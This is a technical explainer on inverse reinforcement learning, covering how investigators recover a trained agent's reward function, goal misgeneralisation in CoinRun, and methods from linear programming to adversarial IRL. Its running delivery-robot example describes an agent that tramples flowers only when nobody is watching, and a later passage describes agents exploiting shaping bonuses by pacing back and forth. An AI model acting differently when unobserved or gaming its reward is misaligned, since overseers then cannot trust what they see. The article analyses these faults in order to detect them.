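# Recovering and checking the reward function of a reinforcement learning agent

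## What it means to recover an agent's reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Designers write it by hand or fit it to people's judgements, and either way it can leave out something people care about. The agent can also learn a different aim that happened to score well during training. Recovering an agent's reward function means working backwards from the agent to a rule that accounts for what it does, so that people can read the rule and compare it with what they wanted.

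The main technique for recovering a reward function is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Someone still has to understand the inferred function and decide whether it is the right one.

### States, actions and returns

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions. The agent's task is to maximize its return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one game or one delivery.

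The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) writes it as a tuple $\langle S, A, R, p \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The reward function $R: S \times A \to \mathbb{R}$ assigns a number to each action in each state, and the transition function $p$ gives the probability of each next state. Some authors write $R(s,a,s')$ so that the reward can also depend on the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include any information from the past that still affects what happens next.

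A policy $\pi$ either names one action per state or gives a probability to each. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows $\pi$. Value is easy to confuse with reward, but a square next to the goal may carry no reward and still have a high value, because the reward is one step away.

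### The delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a yard with a flower bed in it. Three features describe each step: $d=1$ if the robot hands over the parcel, $f=1$ if it enters a flower bed, and $w=1$ if somebody is in the yard. Each is 0 otherwise. The residents want parcels delivered quickly and flowers left alone, which the following reward expresses:

$$10d - 4f - 1$$

The robot has two routes. The shortcut is one step through the flower bed and then the hand-over, so its undiscounted return is $-5 + 9 = 4$. The path is three ordinary steps and then the hand-over, so its undiscounted return is $-3 + 9 = 6$. The path therefore has the higher return under the residents' reward.

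During training, however, the system logged damage to the flowers only when somebody was there to report it. The robot learned to act on a slightly different rule:

$$10d - 4fw - 1$$

The product $fw$ equals 1 only if the robot is in the flower bed while somebody is in the yard. In an empty yard, the robot loses 1 point instead of 5 for a step in the flower bed.

| Route | Intended return | Robot's return, somebody in the yard | Robot's return, empty yard |
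|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Path | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The robot takes the path when somebody is in the yard, as it should, but tramples the flowers when the yard is empty. A resident who goes out to check on the robot sets $w$ to 1 by being there, and so only sees it take the path.

This example uses undiscounted returns throughout. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.8$, the intended return would be 2.2 for the shortcut and about 2.17 for the path, so even a robot that maximised the residents' own reward would go through the flowers. A reward function determines behaviour only together with a discount factor and a map of the yard.

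### Intended, training and recovered rewards

The intended reward expresses what the stakeholders want, here $10d - 4f - 1$. The training reward is the signal the agent received, here $10d - 4fw - 1$ because of the faulty log. The recovered reward is whatever an investigator writes down after studying the robot. A good investigation of this robot recovers the training reward or something equivalent to it, because an investigator who recovered the intended reward would have missed the fault.

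In this version of the story, the robot learned exactly what it was rewarded for in training, but it might not have. If the log were accurate but somebody were in the yard in every training episode, $fw$ would equal $f$ on every training step, and the data would not favour either formula. The robot could then learn the same bad habit even though its training reward was correct.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this second failure. They assume that the training reward is the one the designers meant, and call it the intended objective. The behavioural objective is the reward that the agent appears to optimise. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a behavioural objective that differs from the intended one. In *CoinRun* (2023),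 the condition is that the agent maximises some reward $R'$ in both the training and the test environments, but behaves as a maximiser of the true reward $R$ would only in the training environments. The robot from the occupied yards meets this condition, with $10d - 4fw - 1$ as $R'$ and empty yards as the test environments.

The two failures need different repairs, and a recovered reward helps designers tell them apart. If the recovered reward matches the training reward but not the intended one, the designers should fix the training reward. If it matches neither, they should look at the training environments.

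### Why training on a reward does not put that reward into the agent

In common methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reward affects the policy only through the training updates. The policy network takes in an observation and outputs action probabilities, and no part of it has to compute the reward. Any internal rule that picks the same actions in training will earn the same reward.

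The best-known test uses CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels in which the agent starts on the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Its training reward was consistent with seeking either the colour or the shape, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

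The parts of such an agent can learn different stand-ins for the intended goal, so a single wrong reward function may not describe it. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value of states. In the CoinRun agent, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values near the end wall and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall permeable. If the actor's behavior had matched the critic's values, the agent should have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. Instead, it passed through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases.

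*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines the critic of a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, by changing one thing in a state and holding the rest fixed. The critic had learned real rules of the game, such as when a diamond is collectible, but it also used the agent's inventory to estimate how far the episode had progressed. This estimate is a sensible way to predict the remaining return, but it is a poor guide to what the game rewards. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) studies agents built on language models. It fits linear readouts to the models' hidden states to test whether they encode which action is better, as measured in a grid task by the remaining distance to the goal. It then compares that ordering with the actions the models chose, and concludes that value is represented but does not determine the policy. An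 investigator who finds something like a value inside a network therefore still has to check that the agent acts on it.

Goal misgeneralisation is not inevitable. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that it can occur when training approximately maximises the average return over environments, but not when training minimises the worst expected shortfall from the best achievable return. If one training episode in ten thousand has an empty yard, the robot's trampling the flowers there lowers the average return by only 0.0002 points, which will hardly affect training, but the worst-case shortfall is still the full 2 points. In the paper's grid worlds, existing methods that aim to minimise the worst-case shortfall were more robust than ordinary randomised training, though they did not always find the policy that minimises it.

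A recovered reward is best read as a claim that, over a stated range of situations, the agent behaves as if it were maximising that reward.

### Why look at the reward instead of the policy

Most work on explaining reinforcement learning agents does not try to explain the reward function. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they aim to explain the policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action. Reward functions appear only as a means of explaining one of these.

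Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's magazine introduction to IRL. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used this idea to argue for inspecting the reward function. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky to show that a goal can be simpler to describe than the steps toward it. A passenger whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict where the car will end up. The delivery robot works in a yard of ten squares by ten, with the parcel delivered or not and somebody present or not. That gives 400 states, and a policy needs an entry for each, while the reward needs only three coefficients. Michaud and colleagues expect the difference to widen, since human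 objectives should stay about as complicated as they are while agents become more capable, but they did not measure this.

Their other, more practical reason for inspecting the reward directly is that it distinguishes a wrong reward from a failure in training. Researchers usually judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. If the policy does badly, the reward may be wrong, or training may have failed to find a good policy for a good reward.

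An experiment in the same paper shows a limit of the argument. An agent had to reach a goal block in one of two corners of a small grid. The researchers trained a reward model (a neural network that outputs rewards) on the true rewards, which should be easier than learning from noisy human data. The model still learned the wrong rule, outputting 1 whenever no goal block was visible. This rule works as long as the agent covers the goal block when it reaches it. In a new grid with a goal in both corners, the model's outputs were very inaccurate, but policies trained on them did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward.

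Reading a reward function does not settle whether a fault in it matters. Multiplying every reward by a large positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it. Michaud and colleagues also warn that their methods may miss faults. These problems arise even when investigators can inspect the reward model directly. If they have only a trained agent, they can only guess the reward function from its behaviour, and any simplicity in that guess may come from them rather than from the agent.

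### Levels of access

How much an investigator can learn depends on what there is to work with.

Recordings alone provide the least information about the reward function. If somebody was in the yard during every recorded delivery, $10d - 4f - 1$ and $10d - 4fw - 1$ assign the same reward to every recorded step, and no amount of computation can distinguish them without a further assumption. A few recordings from empty yards would help a great deal, although many other formulas would still fit the same behaviour.

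An investigator who can run the agent in new situations can produce the missing evidence. One delivery in an empty yard, filmed from indoors, shows the robot in the flower bed, which rules out the residents' reward if the robot is reasonably good at maximising its reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), citing work by Amin and Singh from 2016, lists the conditions needed for such experiments to identify a goal even in principle. The observer must see everything relevant and be free to design environments and test the agent in them. The agent must maximise its utility optimally and generalise perfectly to the new environments. The CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic disagreed about the wall, shows how hard the last two conditions are to meet.

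In the third case, the investigator can query a reward model. For example, they can query the reward for a step in the flower bed when the yard is empty, and find that it is −1 where the residents would expect −5, without having to move a robot. Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, query such models by comparing the rewards for a trajectory and an altered version of it. Querying the model gives the best access to the training reward. But an agent trained on the model may have learned something else, so the rewards it returns describe the agent only if tests of the agent's behaviour confirm them.

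### The steps of the task

1. Fix the states, the actions and the features that the reward may depend on, and say which situations the result should cover. An investigator who leaves out $w$ cannot find the robot's fault.
2. Collect the evidence that the level of access allows.
3. Infer the reward functions that fit it. With a reward model to query, this step falls away for the training reward.
4. Find situations in which the remaining candidates predict different actions, and run the agent there if possible.
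5. Make the result readable. A local explanation shows which features produced the reward for one step. A surrogate tree, a small decision tree fitted to imitate the reward function, covers all of them at once. Another option is to learn the reward as a tree or as code in the first place.
6. Measure how far the recovered reward lies from a reference reward, where one exists. Researchers can arrange for one: *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) describes training several agents in one environment, each on a different reward, and testing whether explanations let users pick out the right goal. The answer key is the training reward, so the test presumes that each agent pursues what it was trained on.
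7. Ask the stakeholders whether this is what they meant. For the delivery robot no reference reward exists until somebody does, and a resident who asks about the hours when nobody is home may send the investigator back to the first step for a missing feature.

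## Inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour

Inferring rewards from actions requires an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. If a robot tramples the flowers, its reward function may not penalise this. Or the function may include a penalty, but the robot may lack a map of the path or have a camera that cannot tell flowers from grass. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, point out that an investigator who assumes nothing about an agent's goals or planning can infer nothing useful from its behaviour. They also criticise most inverse reinforcement learning research for assuming that the agent sees the whole state, knows how its environment responds and optimises perfectly.

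The main methods differ in how much error they allow the agent and in whether the investigator needs to know the transition function, also called the environment's dynamics.

### Ng and Russell's linear programme

The oldest method assumes that the agent's policy is exactly optimal. In the simplest version in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the investigator knows the dynamics and the entire policy. The reward function is a vector $R$ with one number per state, and the task is to find the vectors that make this policy optimal.

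Songhwai Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive the answer from the definition of an optimal action, which maximises the reward of the current state plus the discounted value of the states it leads to. The reward of the current state is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and label the actions so that the agent's own choice in every state is $a_1$. The policy is then optimal exactly when $P_{a_1}V \succeq P_a V$ for every other action, where $V$ is the vector of state values. These values are themselves $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, which gives

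$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

The symbol $\succeq$ means that every entry of the vector on the left must be at least zero. Because the condition is linear in $R$, standard linear programming software can search among the rewards that satisfy it.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it too, so Ng and Russell needed a way to choose among solutions. The Gradient explains that they maximised the margin between the agent's action and the next best one. They capped the size of the rewards because the margin could otherwise grow without limit. They then subtracted a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which pushes most entries to zero.

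The delivery robot shows how much these additions decide. Suppose somebody is in the yard and the robot always takes the path. Let $c$ be the reward for any step, $b$ the extra reward for a step in the flower bed and $p$ the extra reward for the hand-over. In the residents' reward these are −1, −4 and 10. The path takes four steps including the hand-over and the shortcut takes two, so the path's return exceeds the shortcut's by

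$$(4c + p) - (2c + b + p) = 2c - b$$

Optimality only requires this to be at least zero. With $c$ fixed at −1 and the other rewards capped at a size of 10, the programme sets $b$ to −10 when $\lambda$ is below 1, and to −2, where the two routes tie, when $\lambda$ is above 1. No value of $\lambda$ singles out −4. Both routes deliver the parcel, so $p$ cancels and the penalty sets it to 0. Anyone reading the output would conclude that the robot earns nothing for deliveries.

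The software is working correctly. If a robot always takes the path, its behaviour shows that the path is better, but not how much better.

Ng and Russell also covered the case where the investigator has only recorded trajectories. They represented the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features, although later methods have used decision trees or code instead. The algorithm starts with random weights and a random policy. It adjusts the weights so that the agent's recorded behaviour scores better than every policy found so far, trains a new policy on the adjusted reward, and repeats. Each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the version without a known transition model as not very practical, though an important first step.

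### Maximum entropy

An agent that sometimes takes the worse route gives away more about its reward than one that never does. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this. If actions have predictable outcomes, their model gives each trajectory $\zeta$ the probability

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

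Here $f_\zeta$ counts how often each feature occurs along the trajectory and $\theta$ holds the reward weights, so the exponent is the trajectory's return. The divisor $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and a trajectory whose return is one point higher than another's is $e$ (about 2.72) times as likely.

The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce the average feature counts in the recordings, and some of them favour one route over another without any basis in the features. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the counts adds no further preferences, and it has this exponential form.

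Suppose now that the delivery robot chooses with some randomness, as agents trained with PPO often do. In 100 runs with somebody in the yard, it takes the path 88 times and the shortcut 12 times. Dividing one probability by the other removes $Z$:

$$\frac{88}{12} = \frac{e^{G_{\text{path}}}}{e^{G_{\text{shortcut}}}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad G_{\text{path}} - G_{\text{shortcut}} = \ln\frac{88}{12} \approx 1.99$$

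The true returns are 6 and 4, so the estimate is almost exact. The difference between the returns equals $2c-b$, so fixing $c=-1$ gives a flower penalty of about 4, which the linear programme could not find.

That figure has considerable sampling error because it comes from only 100 runs. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.4 to 2.6, so the flower penalty could be between 3.4 and 4.6. The calculation also assumes a temperature of 1. The temperature sets how random the choices are, and the general model divides every return by it. A robot with a temperature of 2 and a difference of 4 between the routes would also take the path 88 times in 100, but its flower penalty would be 6. If the robot had taken the path in all 100 runs, the estimated difference would be infinite, so the investigator would need a penalty on large weights, or a prior, to get a finite estimate.

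Adding runs from an empty yard reveals the fault in the robot's reward. The shortcut returns 8 there and the path returns 6, so the robot takes the path about 12 times in 100 and the estimated difference is −2. With $c=-1$, this gives a flower penalty of 0 in an empty yard and 4 in an occupied one. These values match the training reward $10d - 4fw - 1$, except that the 10 remains unknown. An investigator who left out $w$ and pooled the runs would see the path taken 100 times in 200. The estimated difference would be 0 and the flower penalty 2, which is wrong for both kinds of yard.

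With more than a handful of routes, nobody can list the trajectories and take logarithms. Ziebart and colleagues fit the weights by repeating four steps:

1. Start from a guess at the weights.
2. Work backwards from the final states, adding up the exponentiated returns of all the ways to continue from each state. The share that goes through each action is the model's probability for that action.
3. Work forwards from the starting state with these probabilities to find how often the model expects each feature to occur.
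4. Subtract the expected counts from the recorded ones and move the weights in the direction of the difference.

For the occupied yard, the fit starts at $b=0$ and $c=-1$. With these values, the model predicts that the robot will be in the flower bed in 88% of runs, but the recordings show 12%. The gradient for $b$ is therefore $0.12-0.88=-0.76$, so $b$ falls. The prediction drops to 50% at $b=-2$ and to 12% at $b=-4$, where it matches the recordings and the fitting stops. In deterministic environments, every local optimum of this fit is also a global optimum.

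If the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, then once the feature counts match, the model's policy earns as much reward as the agent does, whatever the true weights are. This is about all that someone needs to copy the agent. It is less useful for recovering the weights, because a different reward, such as one that differs by potential shaping, can produce the same behaviour.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 drivers and modelled the road network with more than 300,000 states. They then learned reward weights for 22 features, such as road types, speeds and turns. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route and 75.3% for a maximum-margin method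 related to Ng and Russell's. Predicting routes well does not show that the learned weights match the drivers' own preferences.

A competing model came closer, scoring up to 77.7%. It assigned probabilities to the actions at each junction instead of to whole routes. The paper shows the difference with three equally good routes. If two of them share their first road, the junction model gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, while the maximum-entropy model gives each a third. An investigator using the junction model could therefore mistake an effect of the road layout for a preference.

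The 2008 method is only approximate when actions have uncertain outcomes. It multiplies the exponentiated return by the probability of the outcomes, which makes it overestimate how much the agent will favour gambles. For example, one action might return 0 or 10 with equal probability, while another always returns 6. The gamble averages 5, but the logarithm of its average exponentiated return is about 9.3, so the model predicts that the agent will prefer it. Ziebart and colleagues justified the approximation by assuming that randomness in the environment has little effect on behaviour.

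Maximum causal entropy IRL removes the problem by averaging over the environment's randomness before exponentiating. The probability of an action becomes proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where the Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, plus a bonus for keeping later choices random. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

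### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The maximum-entropy fit returns one set of weights even when the recordings support many. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute a probability for every candidate reward function. They start with a prior, which states how plausible each candidate is before any recordings, and update it with each recorded action. The update uses the likelihood of that action under the candidate reward $R$:

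$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a',R)}}$$

$Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and then acting optimally under $R$. The inverse temperature $\alpha$ measures how reliably the agent picks good actions.

With only two candidate reward functions for the delivery robot, $10d-4f-1$ and $10d-4fw-1$, equal priors and $\alpha=1$, recordings from occupied yards leave each candidate with a probability of 50%. In an empty yard, the robot would take the shortcut with a probability of 12% under the first candidate and 88% under the second, so one recording of it doing so raises the second candidate's probability to 88%. Another such recording raises it to 98%. These probabilities also show when the recordings are not enough to distinguish the candidates, which a single best estimate would not show.

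Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent is trying to maximise its return rather than taking random actions to explore, and that its policy does not change over time. Neither assumption holds for an agent recorded in the middle of training.

There are far too many possible reward functions to list, so the PolicyWalk algorithm takes a random walk among them. It starts from a random reward vector and its optimal policy. It then proposes a neighbouring vector, checks whether the old policy is still optimal there, and updates the policy if not. If the new vector is more probable, the algorithm moves to it; otherwise it moves only some of the time. After many moves, the visited vectors approximate the full distribution, and their average is the estimate. Reusing the old policy saves much of the planning that each new candidate would otherwise require.

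They tested this on random environments of 10 to 1,000 states with two imperfect agents. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. The paper also proves that the two methods give the same result when the agent is optimal, its whole policy is available, the prior is Laplacian (which favours rewards near zero), and the investigator picks the single most probable reward function. The penalty on large rewards in Ng and Russell's linear programme therefore amounts to a prior belief that most states carry no reward.

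Computing time has been the main obstacle to using the method on larger problems. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents an algorithm that samples Q-values instead of rewards. Finding the Q-values for a given reward requires planning, while finding the reward for given Q-values takes much less computation. The algorithm scales better than PolicyWalk on problems with discrete states and is the first sampling algorithm of this kind to work in continuous spaces, where positions and speeds can take any value.

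### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

All of these calculations become difficult when the investigator does not know the dynamics, or when the reward needs a neural network to express it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method, AIRL, that needs only the ability to run a second agent in the same environment. This second agent, the imitator, competes with a network called the discriminator:

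1. Record trajectories from the original agent.
2. Run the imitator and record its trajectories.
3. Train the discriminator to tell the two sets apart.
4. Reward the imitator for steps that the discriminator attributes to the original agent, and update its policy.
5. Return to step 2 until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart.

The discriminator has a special form so that a reward can be extracted from it:

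$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

$D$ is the estimated probability that a step came from the original agent, $\pi$ is the imitator's policy and $f$ is the function to be learned. The imitator's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi$. Maximising the expected reward therefore means maximising expected $f$ plus the policy's entropy, as in maximum causal entropy.

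Suppose the imitator starts by choosing each route at the fork in the yard half the time, while the robot takes the path in 88% of runs. A perfect discriminator gives the imitator a reward of $\ln(0.88/0.5)\approx 0.57$ for the path and $\ln(0.12/0.5)\approx -1.43$ for the shortcut, so the imitator shifts towards the path. Once it also takes the path 88% of the time, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0 for both routes, so neither $D$ nor the reward contains any information about the robot's goal. The function $f$ still does, because it equals $\ln 0.88$ for the path and $\ln 0.12$ for the shortcut, a difference of 1.99 as before.

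Left at that, $f$ is only another way of writing the robot's policy. It gives the advantage of each action, meaning how much better the action is than the agent's average prospects in that state, and the advantage mixes the reward with the layout of the yard. If somebody moves the fence, the old advantages may favour a route that no longer exists. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts:

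$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms with $h$ have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the effect of the layout and leave $g$ to represent the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that at the optimum $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the value function plus a constant. The proof requires that outcomes are deterministic, that the true reward depends only on the current state and that the environment's states are sufficiently connected. The delivery robot's reward could meet the second condition, since "in the flower bed" and "parcel just delivered" can both be parts of the state, but a penalty for braking hard could not, because it depends on the robot's action.

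In a random environment with 16 states, the version with $g(s)$ recovered the true reward. When $g$ could also depend on the action, it recovered the advantages instead. In a new environment with different transitions, the policy trained on this second reward did only slightly better than random. In a harder test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from the running of a simulated four-legged robot, disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The new policy scored 130.3 by crawling forwards, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. A policy transferred from an imitation method that learns no reward scored −58.8. The state-only reward evidently carried over a good part of the goal, but either the reward or the training could explain why the new policy scored less than half as much as the one trained on the true reward.

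### The text summariser

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022) used AIRL to explain a neural network that summarises news articles, where each word it writes is an action. They first trained the network by reinforcement learning on ROUGE, which measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. They then used AIRL to train an imitator with the same architecture, on a data set with 287,113 training articles.

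| Score on test articles | Original | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 42.80 | 14.21 |
| ROUGE-2 (pairs of words) | 19.12 | 8.23 |
| ROUGE-L (longest common sequence) | 27.96 | 8.11 |

Xie and colleagues next passed the original summariser's summaries through the discriminator and looked for patterns in the rewards it gave each word. Possessive wh-pronouns such as "whose" earned the most on average. The rewards depended most on how often a word appeared in the summaries, with a normalised mutual information of 0.42 (0 means no dependence). The figure was 0.24 for word length and 0.20 for part of speech. They concluded that the summariser favours pronouns over nouns.

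They do not think the imitator's low scores undermine these findings. They say the imitator reproduced the original "up to the degree that AIRL and IRL usually perform", and that the results show the framework works. However, they list as a limitation that popular IRL techniques only partly reach the performance of the agent they imitate.

The guarantee that $f$ equals the original agent's advantage holds only once the imitator matches the original, so it does not apply to an imitator with a third of the original's ROUGE-1 score. On four standard control tasks, which are simpler problems, Fu and colleagues found that AIRL's imitators came close to the agents they copied. The low score does not prove that the recovered reward is wrong, since the imitator's training may be at fault. Xie and colleagues report that the trained discriminator could still tell the two agents apart and gave higher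 rewards to text like the original's. This suggests that the imitator could have earned more reward than it did, so at least part of the gap in scores probably comes from its training.

But if the imitator writes clumsy summaries, word frequency alone may be enough for the discriminator to recognise the original, and training would not push it to learn anything subtler. The strong link between rewards and word frequency could therefore reflect the imitator's mistakes as much as the original's objective. Even a perfect imitator would not have solved this problem, because Xie and colleagues analysed the discriminator's output as a whole instead of $g$ alone, and let $g$ depend on the action. At the optimum, $f$ would then amount to the log-probability that the original gave each word, which an investigator can read directly from the summariser.

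Unusually, the training reward in this experiment was known. It was ROUGE, so Xie and colleagues could have scored a varied set of summaries with both ROUGE and the recovered reward, and checked whether the two ranked them alike. Without that comparison, the preference for pronouns is a hypothesis to test. The summariser is also smaller than the large language models to which researchers have since applied IRL.

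### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on the size of the state space and on what the investigator knows about the dynamics.

| What the investigator has | Method to start with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Few states, known dynamics, a complete and optimal policy | Linear programme | The cap and the penalty set the size of the rewards |
| Few states, known dynamics, limited or inconsistent recordings | Bayesian IRL | Slow, and sensitive to the prior |
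| Many states, known dynamics, a short list of features | Maximum entropy, or maximum causal entropy where chance matters | Needs an assumed temperature |
| Many states, unknown dynamics, an environment to run an imitator in | Adversarial IRL | Means little if the imitator falls short |

"Few" here means up to about a thousand states, the largest number in Ramachandran and Amir's tests. The delivery robot has only 400, and Bayesian IRL would suit it best because the recordings may not reveal the role of $w$, and the method's output would show if they don't. An investigator who has neither the dynamics nor an environment to run things in must first estimate the transition probabilities from the recordings. The estimates will be worst in states the agent seldom visited, which are often where two candidate rewards disagree.

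If an agent can be rerun, new recordings often help more than a better algorithm. For example, they can replace the assumption that the step cost is 1. Suppose the investigator puts up a fence that lengthens the path from three ordinary steps to five before the hand-over, and with somebody in the yard the robot now takes each route half the time. The even split means that the difference between the returns, now $4c-b$, is 0. The earlier runs gave $2c-b=2$. Together the two equations give $c=-1$ and $b=-4$. The temperature is still an assumption, and the reward for a delivery still cancels.

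Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a general version of this for agents that follow the maximum-entropy model. Recordings of behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. Adding the fence takes an afternoon, whereas changing the discount factor usually means training the agent again.

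## Narrowing down the rewards that fit the same behaviour

Even with unlimited recordings of an agent, many reward functions fit its behaviour. Some of these differ only in ways that never affect a choice, so an investigator can treat them as equivalent. Others lead to the same behaviour in the recorded environment but different behaviour in a new one. To tell those apart, the investigator needs either more tests or an assumption that can't be checked against the recordings.

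### Changes that never affect a choice

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by it too, so the best route stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a less obvious change that also preserves the best policy, potential shaping. It gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

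$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a trajectory from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the potential of each state in between enters the return twice, with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign on departure. Both terms carry the same discount, so they cancel and only the two ends remain:

$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of 0, the returns of all trajectories from the same starting state change by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

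If the flower-bed tile has a potential of 5 and all other states have 0, without discounting, the residents' own reward for entering the flower bed becomes −5 + 5 = 0, and the reward for the hand-over from there becomes 9 − 5 = 4. The shortcut still returns 4 and the path still returns 6, so the robot still takes the path. But the reward for entering the flower bed no longer shows a penalty, while the faulty training reward gives −1 for that step in an empty yard. A resident who compared only the rewards for that step would reject the harmless function and accept the faulty one.

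The condition on the final state matters because, without it, the robot could gain from breaking down. If its battery died in the flower bed and ended the episode there, the robot would keep the 5 points.

Designers also use shaping on purpose, to speed up learning by rewarding progress. Suppose they give the robot a bonus of 3 points for each step towards the door and no bonus or extra penalty for a step away. If every step also carries a penalty of 1, each two-step round trip earns 1 point, and the robot can do better by going back and forth than by delivering. Subtracting 3 points for each step away would cancel the bonus over a round trip. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" of this back-and-forth kind to bonuses that are not differences in potential. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment,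 any change that is not a difference in potential can alter the best policy, apart from positive scaling.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best when episodes never end, but the robot's episodes end at the hand-over. Subtracting another 2 points from the reward at each step would lower the path's return to −2 and the shortcut's to 0, so the robot would switch to the shortcut.

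### What unlimited recordings leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions still fit unlimited data of a given kind from one environment.

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| The best policy, including all equally good actions | Anything that keeps the same actions best in every state |
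| The policy of a noisy agent, as in maximum causal entropy or Bayesian IRL | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| People's noisy comparisons of pieces of trajectory | Changes to steps that can never happen |

Noise makes people's comparisons more informative, just as it does an agent's choices. Noisy answers show how far apart two trajectories are in reward, whereas noise-free answers would only rank them. Skalse and colleagues warn that this extra information depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

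S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose a gust at a windy corner of the path blows the robot into the flower bed one time in five. Under the residents' reward, passing the corner earns −5 if the robot lands in the flowers and −1 if it stays out, which averages −1.8. A function that gives +3 for landing in the flowers and −3 for staying out also averages −1.8. The robot can only choose whether to pass the corner, so its behaviour in this yard fits both functions. If the wind picks up and the gust comes half the time, the averages become −3 and 0, and the two functions can lead to different routes.

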